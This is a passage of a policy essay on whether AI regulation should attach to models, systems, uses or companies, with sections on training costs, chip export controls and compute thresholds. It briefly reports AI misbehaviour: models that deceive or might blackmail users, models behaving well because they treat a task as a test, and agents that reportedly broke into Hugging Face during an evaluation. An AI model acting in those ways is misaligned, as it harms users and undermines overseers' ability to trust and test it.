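The Act therefore attaches duties to both the model (the trained weights) and the system (the product built around them, including its instructions, tools and filters). A law can also attach to a use, such as deciding who gets a loan, regardless of the technology the bank employs. Or it can attach to the company that develops frontier models and cover whatever that company builds.

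### Rules on uses, and AI as "normal technology"

The best-known case for concentrating on uses comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue roughly as follows:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on context. A phishing email is an ordinary email, and the malicious part is the page or attachment it leads to.
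2. The model often lacks that context, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. A model that refused everything an attacker might use would therefore refuse a great deal of legitimate work, and a more permissive one would help attackers.
4. Defences work better where the harm would occur. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person consented. They do want companies that host models to have one duty, which is to monitor for misuse and report it. A company can learn much more from an account's record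 of hundreds of requests than from any single request.

The pair widened the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They think regulators are right to emphasise the use of AI over its development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements for developers.

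They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to make society better at withstanding it. Examples include early warning systems, adverse event reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for software makers to find flaws in their own products. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning limits on who can obtain powerful models, such as licences or a ban on open weights. They consider it unenforceable because the knowledge needed to train models is already widespread, and fragile because a flaw in one of a few permitted models would affect every product built on it. They acknowledge that wide access to models helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

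*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI will change the economy slowly but argued that its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. The paper considers an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal legislative process. The paper does not claim that slow adoption protects anyone from misuse, since attackers need not wait for companies to reorganise. It relies instead on defenders being able to use the same tools, and concedes that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. It also admits that the US government is poor at the patient funding and coordination that resilience requires. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a country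 that declines to restrict models and then fails to invest in resilience has neither protection.

The first two premises are convincing for phishing emails but less so for an agent that researches the target, writes the message and logs in with the stolen password, because such an agent can see most of the attack. An attacker can still divide the attack among several accounts, but has to do more of the work. O'Keefe (2024) argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

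*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also questions the label, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI isn't continuous with past technologies. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, notes that the argument for treating AI as normal technology doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. That argument therefore gives opponents of all AI legislation less support than the label might suggest.

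A model may also cause harm without being misused. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a tendency to deceive would arise in training, where users can neither detect nor correct it. Regulating users makes little sense if the model might blackmail them. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, and that developers can treat deception as an engineering problem. The findings on evaluation awareness weaken this argument, because a model may behave well in a minor task partly because it treats the task as a test.

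Rules on uses can also burden more people than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, which lawmakers seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking or healthcare. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. Lawmakers could fix this by covering only final decisions, so the example is more a problem with the bill's definition than with rules on uses in general. But the definition is hard to get right. *AI as Normal Technology* itself warns against labelling whole fields such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", since the tasks within each range from making decisions about people to reading scanned text.

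### Rules on systems

The main argument for regulating the system is that the company that builds the product controls it. That company chooses the model's instructions, the tools and data the model can reach, the filters around it and whether a person checks its work, all of which affect how the model behaves in use. The company also says what the product is for, which gives a regulator a function to test. A rule on systems therefore places the duty on a company that can both meet it and prove that it has.

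This works less well for products like ChatGPT, which are complete systems but have no more definite purpose than the models inside them. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, gives further reasons to doubt it. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and product rules consider such harms one field at a time, with nobody responsible for weighing the overall benefits against the harms. Under liability law, a company gets no credit for the people its system has helped. Strict liability for an autonomous agent also does little good if the company cannot predict what the agent will do, because the company may decide not to deploy it.

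Leicht adds that some effects are not caused by any single product. If smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, the damage did not come from the decision to release any one phone or app. Product rules also miss models that developers use only internally. Leicht would rather regulate inputs, such as the companies that build models and the control of chips and data, and accepts that this would allow some scams and job losses that other rules might have prevented.

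Product regulators weigh benefits against harms. They approve toxic cancer drugs, for example, because the drugs help patients who might otherwise die. But they weigh these for a stated use, so they would find a general assistant much harder to assess than a cancer-screening tool. Companies in the EU will have to follow product liability rules for AI systems despite this difficulty, because the new Product Liability Directive covers them.

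### Rules on models

Anderljung and colleagues want legal duties to begin during development, because sector-specific rules miss many of the people who might do harm, and because thieves may steal a model's weights before release. If this is right, the developer may be the last law-abiding company to control a dangerous capability, so the law has to apply to the developer.

The proposal deliberately leaves out narrow models, even dangerous ones. Someone who trains a model specifically to find toxic compounds has shown their intent, and existing law can deal with them fairly easily. The developer of a general-purpose model may create the same capability without intending to, so there is no intent to serve as a warning.

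Some developers now ask for rules that attach to the model. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block a release, according to the Indian news outlet Public TV. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Regulating the model also has a practical advantage, because when a developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse certain requests, every product built on that model benefits.

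The main objection to regulating the model is that it is a poor unit for the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it. Developers also fine-tune models, combine them and add tools to them, and it isn't clear which of these changes should count as a new model and require fresh disclosures. Training compute is only a rough way to decide which models to cover. A law that instead covered models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties.

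They think these questions can be answered, and laws often work with imprecise categories. Their stronger argument is that a regulator that looks only at models would miss risks that don't come from a model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or the developer might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such things.

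### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose "entity-based" regulation, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the law applies to it. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. By their count, only five to ten US companies build frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They argue that much of the risk depends on how these companies handle security, staff, testing and internal use. They also argue that the companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models, and that legislators without technical training can understand a budget.

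The case for regulating the company draws on precedents from finance and insurance. US law regulates many banks according to characteristics of the bank, such as its size, partly because financial products change quickly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. It regulates drugs individually because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory because of something its maker does. A frontier model that its developer hosts and keeps updating seems more like a bank account than a drug.

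Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the duties would be, which could range from publishing information to inspections like those at nuclear power plants. A covered company might have to report regularly on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and also report major decisions in between. Nobody would then need to decide what counts as a new model.

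A company might try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with so few companies involved, they could easily spot the split. A harder problem is that a company below the spending threshold could develop a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. But they say they have no very good answer for smaller developers, and that restricting possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

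The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by a working group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, considers generic developer-level thresholds, such as the number of employees, generally undesirable because they take too little account of what is particular to AI. A large retailer with a harmless model could exceed such a threshold, while a small laboratory with a powerful model could fall below it. Counting only spending on AI research would exclude the retailer and capture some of these laboratories, since powerful models are expensive, but an efficient developer could still stay under a $1 billion threshold.

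A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible intermediate step, that training a large enough model could bring a company under rules that cover its conduct as a whole. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is similar. It applies to developers that have trained a model above a compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

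### Three cases

The differences are clearer in three hypothetical cases. In the first, a small company builds a tool on a general-purpose model to rank emergency patients by urgency. In the second, someone assembles an agent from several models. In the third, a developer uses its strongest model only internally.

| | Rule on the model | Rule on the system | Rule on the use | Rule on the company |
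|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital triage tool** | Covers the developer, but its tests may reveal little about triage | Works well, because there is a stated purpose to test | Covers the hospital | Probably misses the toolmaker |
| **Agent built from several models** | May clear each model separately | Works if one company supplies the whole agent | Covers the user, mostly after harm | Works if one large developer controls the models |
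| **Model used only internally** | Depends on whether duties begin with training or release | Mostly misses it | Leaves gaps where no law covers the activity | Works well |

The triage tool is close to an ordinary medical device. Its maker can test it on past patients' records and measure how often it ranks a heart attack too low. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk purpose. The maker still depends on the model's developer for information, and if the developer updates the model, the maker may have to repeat the tests.

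The case is less clear if no such tool exists and nurses paste their notes into a general chatbot. The chatbot's provider never intended it for triage and may have forbidden that use. If the hospital makes this its normal practice, it may become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it is badly equipped to meet.

On agents, Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one powerful model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its tests, yet the two together could be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should worry a regulator less than one large model, just because each took less compute to train. If one developer owns all the parts, a rule on companies can cover the combination. If a user downloads the parts from different sources and joins them at home, nobody has supplied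 a finished system and no single developer controls it. *AI as Normal Technology* argues for downstream defences because an attacker can combine harmless steps where the model cannot detect the combination, and that argument looks right for systems that users assemble themselves.

Rules that depend on a product or a customer are hardest to apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Securities law would cover the trading, but there might be no equivalent law if the developer used the model for AI research instead. Under the European Union's definitions, a company can "put into service" a system for its own use, but the definition does not mention models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds "key limitations" in the Act's duty to report incidents like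 the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

No single object of regulation covers all three cases, which is a good reason to regulate in layers, as the EU does. But layers also have drawbacks. Leicht criticizes the AI Act for applying general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements to the same system. The maker of a triage tool, for example, has to comply with both the Act and medical device law.

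### Operating systems and spreadsheets

General-purpose software existed long before frontier models, and no law ever required Microsoft to list the ways people would use Excel. Some of those uses went wrong. In 2020, nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests in England reached contact tracers late because a spreadsheet file ran out of rows. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in the "London Whale" trades, after errors in a risk model that ran partly on spreadsheets contributed to an underestimate of the risk. Regulators fined the bank for its poor controls but took no action against Microsoft over Excel.

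Operating systems are subject to some regulation. Competition authorities pursued Microsoft for years over how it used its control of Windows, an example of regulating a company. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act lists operating systems among the products that need closer attention to security, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. These rules address market power and vulnerability to attack, but they do not make the maker of an operating system responsible for the crimes people plan on it.

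The policy worked partly because users of general-purpose software had to supply most of the skill themselves. Excel would add up a fraudster's figures, but the fraudster had to know how to commit fraud. Defenders also adapted, as Narayanan and Kapoor recount in their reply to Thompson. The worms that once spread across the internet led to better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restrictions on who could own a computer.

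The precedent set by spreadsheets still holds for many uses of a frontier model. When a company uses a model to summarise contracts or a hospital uses one to rank patients, the organisation decides what the model is for and can check its work, so rules on the system or the use can do most of what is needed. The precedent is much weaker when a model supplies dangerous skills that the user lacks, and it offers no guidance when a model acts against the wishes of both its user and its developer.

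## What training takes: chips, money and few producers

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI companies by their research budgets makes sense only because frontier models cost so much to train. A budget test would have been useless against earlier dangerous software, since a student with a home computer can write a virus. How well the rule would work depends on what a training run costs, what the money buys and how long the cost stays high.

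### One training run in numbers

Take a model with 200 billion active weights (the ones it uses on each token) and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, can in theory perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second in a common number format. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, so suppose it manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The run then needs

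$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 4.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{chip-seconds} \approx 12.5\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

A single chip would take more than 1,400 years to complete the training run. Ten thousand chips working together would finish in 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay $25 million.

The assumptions are roughly realistic. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 2.66 million chip-hours. By the same formula, each chip performed about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. DeepSeek estimated that the full training cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments.

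Training compute is proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a developer who doubles both pays four times as much. The larger model in the earlier example would cost $125 million to train at these rates.

### The rest of the bill

The $25 million pays for one successful run. It excludes the experiments used to choose which run to attempt, failed runs, staff, data and most post-training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful public attempt to add some of these costs, using data up to 2023.

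Because chips are still worth something after a training run, Cottier and colleagues count only the hardware value lost during the run. They assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. If each of the 10,000 chips in the example costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the hardware costs $400 million to buy, but the run uses up only about $18 million of its value. For OpenAI's GPT-4, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final run cost $40 million in lost value and energy. The barrier for a newcomer is the purchase price, unless someone is willing to rent out that many chips at once.

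They estimate that developing a model takes, in total, between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run. They also estimate that research staff, including the company shares they receive, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of four models they studied closely. Applying both ranges to the example raises the $25 million to about $40 million to $200 million, excluding the cost of data and the data-centre building. This range may be too low for a current model, because the compute multiplier comes from models trained before developers spent heavily on post-training.

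Costs have also risen quickly. Among 41 models that were near the frontier when released, the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that trend held from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027, 3.8 years later, a run would then cost about 28 times as much as GPT-4's ($2.4^{3.8}$), or about $1.1 billion. Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that a developer would spend close to that on a run the same year.

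Outsiders can't easily check the forecast, because developers now publish little about their training runs. Estimates of what whole companies spend are more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that employs several of the paper's authors, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. About $5 billion of that went to research and development, and less than half of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. If that split is typical, a regulator who looks only at final runs sees a small part of what a frontier developer does with its chips, and annual research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, looks like a better measure of a company than the cost of its largest run.

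### How long the field stays small

High costs limit how many companies a regulator has to supervise, and *Certified Safe* lists the small number of models as one reason approval before release could work. An agency with a few dozen specialists could study each frontier model in detail, which no agency could do for every new program.

But the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, partly because researchers keep finding ways to do it with less compute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide enough to suggest that researchers don't agree on how to measure this. Hardware performance per dollar has also improved by about 38% a year, on the trend that Cottier and colleagues use. Combining that trend with the slowest estimate of compute savings, matching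 the $25 million run would cost about $6 million after one year and $350,000 after three.

Frontier training runs can become more expensive even as any given capability becomes cheaper to produce, because developers spend the savings on more capable models. So there are few producers at the frontier, but the number of companies that could produce a particular capability grows every year. If a regulator is worried about whatever the most capable model can do, it can concentrate on a few developers for as long as frontier training stays expensive. If it is worried about one particular skill, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, supervising those developers is enough for only a few years after the skill first appears.

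Open weights can shorten that time considerably. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag between the frontier and the best open-weight models at about four months. People who could never afford a training run can therefore obtain a recent model's abilities. This doesn't mean that there are many producers, since companies that publish weights may spend a great deal on training. Four months is an average across many abilities, and the lag on a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

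### What high costs do to rules and incentives

Supporters of regulation often argue that rules cost little compared with a training run, but this depends on how much the run costs. Suppose a law obliges a developer to employ 20 people on testing and reporting. At the median pay that Cottier and colleagues use, $330,000 a year, this costs $6.6 million a year. That is less than 1% of the cost of a $1 billion run but over a quarter of the cost of a $25 million run, so the duty could favour the largest companies.

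Delay can cost a developer more than compliance staff. Renting ten thousand chips costs $480,000 a day, so a developer that leaves them idle for 30 days while it waits for permission to train pays $14.4 million. A 30-day wait after training wastes less hardware, because the chips can start on other work, but it would use up a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models. The argument that rules are cheap is therefore convincing for reporting and for tests that run alongside development, but weaker for approvals with no deadline.

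High training costs also put pressure on a developer to release its model, even though in theory it should ignore money already spent and weigh only the gains from release against the risks. Its investors and lenders expect revenue, and the model will lose much of its commercial value once rivals catch up. This is a good reason to carry out some checks before training, when the developer has less to lose by changing its plans. Developers can still resist the pressure, because they can earn something from internal use and a harmful release can drive customers away.

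Cottier and colleagues point out that having few frontier developers could help them coordinate on safety, but could also leave a powerful technology without enough public oversight. Universities can test models that companies let them use, but they mostly cannot train comparable ones to find out why a model behaves as it does. Some governments subsidise computing power for researchers outside the large companies. Open weights also help these researchers, although they don't give outsiders a say in what the next model learns.

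### Expensive software of the ordinary kind

Some earlier software was also expensive. England's National Programme for IT was a plan for shared electronic patient records in the National Health Service. In 2013, two years after the government announced it would dismantle the programme, MPs put its cost at nearly £10 billion. Activision told a US court that one of its Call of Duty games had cost about $700 million. Either sum would have paid for the example training run many times over.

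More training compute usually makes a frontier model more capable overall, so the amount a company spends on training is at least loosely connected to how much harm the model can do. For ordinary software that connection is weak, and nobody proposed licensing the makers of expensive games because there was no reason to.

The health service and the game studio spent their money mostly on people, who could work in ordinary offices on ordinary computers. A frontier developer pays people too, but it also has to gather thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings and power them for weeks.

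### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power gives governments a better point of control than anything else that goes into a model. Four properties support the argument:

- **Detectable.** Large training runs need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and heavy cooling, all of which leave traces.
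- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it or disconnect it. A chip that is busy with one company's work cannot do another's at the same time.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, which gives a law something definite to refer to.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

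The paper rates the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Excludable** | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| **Quantifiable** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Concentrated supply** | High | Low | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but they fit the history of software fairly well. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. It failed because anyone who had read a description of the method could pass it on. A government that restricts chips can at least know that its own exporters have not made copies available to everyone.

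Controls on chips restrict the training of AI models much more than their use. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. Sastry and colleagues think rules on deployment alone would miss too much, because a regulator could hardly find every small group of machines running a copy. They also warn that monitoring computing power can expose private or commercially sensitive work, and that deciding who gets chips gives an authority a great deal of power. They suggest exempting small-scale computing and periodically reviewing which technologies to control.

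Controlling computers rather than software is an old idea. During the Cold War and afterwards, the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, and it repeatedly had to raise the permitted speed as ordinary machines caught up. Controls on AI chips have the same problem, but the supply of the most advanced chips is much more concentrated than the supply of computers was in the 1990s.

### Selling chips to China

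The United States already restricts access to advanced AI chips, though mainly to keep military and technological rivals from catching up. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of these chips to China.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally presumed that it would refuse an export licence for a chip like Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that the government would allow exports of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200.

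The conditions depend heavily on the fact that people can count and measure chips:

- The chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, must be below 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H200 scores about 16,000.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
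- The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports on licensing records that a congressional committee chair released. By 11 May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

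By count, 880,000 chips would fill 88 clusters the size of the one in the example. Congress could argue about the figure because licences refer to physical objects and name their buyers. No government ever had such a count for copies of an encryption program. But a good count doesn't make a policy strict or consistent, because the people who issue the licences can loosen the control as easily as tighten it. Members of both parties now want Congress to limit that discretion. The revised version of the proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them.

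### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting time on chips in another country and sending its data and code over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this trade grew. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention rented computing. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

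On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim rule against this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in scope, including China, Russia and Iran.

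The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a foreign data centre later starts to provide restricted access, that change of use requires permission. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. Exporters must ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

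The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips would need 16,700 hours, or nearly two years, for the example run, so the limit looks strict for now. But if the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, those chips could train an equally capable model in under eight months next year and in about 11 weeks the year after. The government would then have to lower the limit each year to keep it as strict.

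Some customers may also try to stay under the limit by renting from several providers. In principle the rule covers this, because it adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads. But BIS still has to discover the link, and an exporter in California may know very little about its customer's customer in Malaysia.

Separate provisions require a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A data centre may also serve a restricted company without a licence if the chips are used only to recommend products or content and someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

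The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited some rentals. WilmerHale says the existing requirement covers a customer that uses more than half of a data centre's capacity. That threshold may explain why, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

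If a court accepted BIS's earlier view, the government would have strong control over chips but only weak control over the computation done on them. The dispute matters beyond China because any future law that supervises training through chips will face the same question about rented chips.

The interim rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with different limits for different groups of countries. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Within two years, the US government wrote worldwide licensing rules, abandoned them, opened sales to China and tightened the rules on rentals. Chips may give governments some control over AI, but companies that plan data centres years ahead can't be sure how governments will use it.

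### Checking what chips do

An export licence specifies where a chip should go, but the government has little evidence of what happens afterwards. Many researchers therefore want chips, or equipment near them, to report where the chips are or how they are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 such mechanisms and rates how close each is to working.

The simplest methods rely on information that already exists. Cloud companies keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also distinguish training from other work by patterns in power use and network traffic, and did so correctly 95% of the time in one set of tests covering ten kinds of model. Those tests took place in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tried the method against a customer who disguises a training run as something else.

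A more ambitious idea is to put the meter inside the chip. In one design, small security blocks hold an allowance of computation that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence that the blocks can verify. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the world's chips have the meter. Existing chips already count the operations they perform, but engineers designed these counters for finding bugs, and an owner who controls the firmware could interfere with them.

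The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least developed. A treaty partner would want proof that a rival had not trained a forbidden model, and that proof has to hold up even if a state with excellent engineers tries to defeat it. For domestic law, billing records and inspections may be enough, since a large company risks heavy penalties if it lies to its own government. Ansari suggests that treaty hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as seals and cameras do at nuclear sites, because nobody can build a tamper-proof chip.

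It is easier to check where a chip is than who is using it. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia, under pressure after allegations about one of its largest customers, has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. This would reveal that a chip had moved from Singapore to Shanghai, but not that a customer in Shanghai was remotely using a chip in Singapore.

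### Smuggling and scattered clusters

The customer was Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. It was accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, and Commerce agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling. On 23 November, Commerce added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Separately, Tom's Hardware reported that advanced Nvidia B300 chips had turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Cases like these show that chips get past the controls, but not how many.

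Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.1 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Most are probably in ordinary commercial use. But Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and the example run needed only 10,000.

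Enforcing an international agreement can be divided into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips looks feasible while so few factories make them. Inspectors can watch a known data centre and, as a last resort, have its power cut off. Finding hidden data centres fails first. Satellites reliably detect those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The example run would need a cluster of about that size. If the same capability needed a third of the compute, 3,300 chips could finish in the same 52 days, and satellite monitoring might well miss the building.

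A developer could also divide the run among several smaller sites. Fourteen sites with 750 chips each would slightly exceed the 10,000 in the example. But chips training one model have to keep combining their changes to its weights. For 200 billion weights at two bytes each, that means sending 400 gigabytes, which takes about 53 minutes at one gigabit per second. Conventional training combines the changes at every step, often seconds apart, so a connection this slow would leave the chips idle nearly all the time. Newer methods let each site take hundreds of steps between exchanges, which makes distributed training more practical, but developers have not shown publicly that it works as well at frontier scale.

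Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraining AI development. He considers several responses. Governments could limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Each would affect more people who are doing nothing wrong. If training a dangerous model eventually took only one consumer graphics card, he thinks controls based on computing power would probably stop working.

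Chip controls can delay the development of a dangerous model, but how long depends on algorithmic progress, which governments don't control and researchers can barely measure. The controls are also of limited use once the model exists. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no inspector can prove that a company has deleted every copy. A government that wants to stop a particular model by controlling chips therefore has to act before or during the training run.

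## Training compute as a legal threshold

A government that wants to act before or during a training run needs a legal test it can apply before the model exists. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Earlier software law had no similar test, because the number of calculations a company performed while developing a payroll program, for example, would not have indicated what the program could do. The nearest precedent is the old limit on supercomputer exports, which was based on a machine's speed.

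### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance, and researchers largely agree on how to calculate it. Most lawmakers would probably prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, when someone may already have stolen the weights.

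Outsiders can also, in principle, check the figure against cloud companies' billing records, but they mostly don't. Ansari found in April 2026 that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent way to verify what developers report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that a law can fail if each company decides for itself whether it applies. They cite earlier experience in New York, where many companies published nothing and nobody could easily tell whether they were exempt or ignoring the rules.

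A compute threshold also exempts small developers without a legal definition of "small". At the price assumed earlier, $25 million for $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP costs about $140,000, one of $10^{25}$ about $14 million, and one of $10^{26}$ about $140 million.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Effect of crossing the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
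| **EU AI Act: general-purpose models** | $10^{23}$ FLOP | The model generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Indicates that the model is general-purpose | Non-binding Commission guidelines, July 2025 |
| **EU AI Act: systemic risk** | $10^{25}$ FLOP | The Commission can also designate models below the line | A presumption that the developer can contest, and a duty to notify | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
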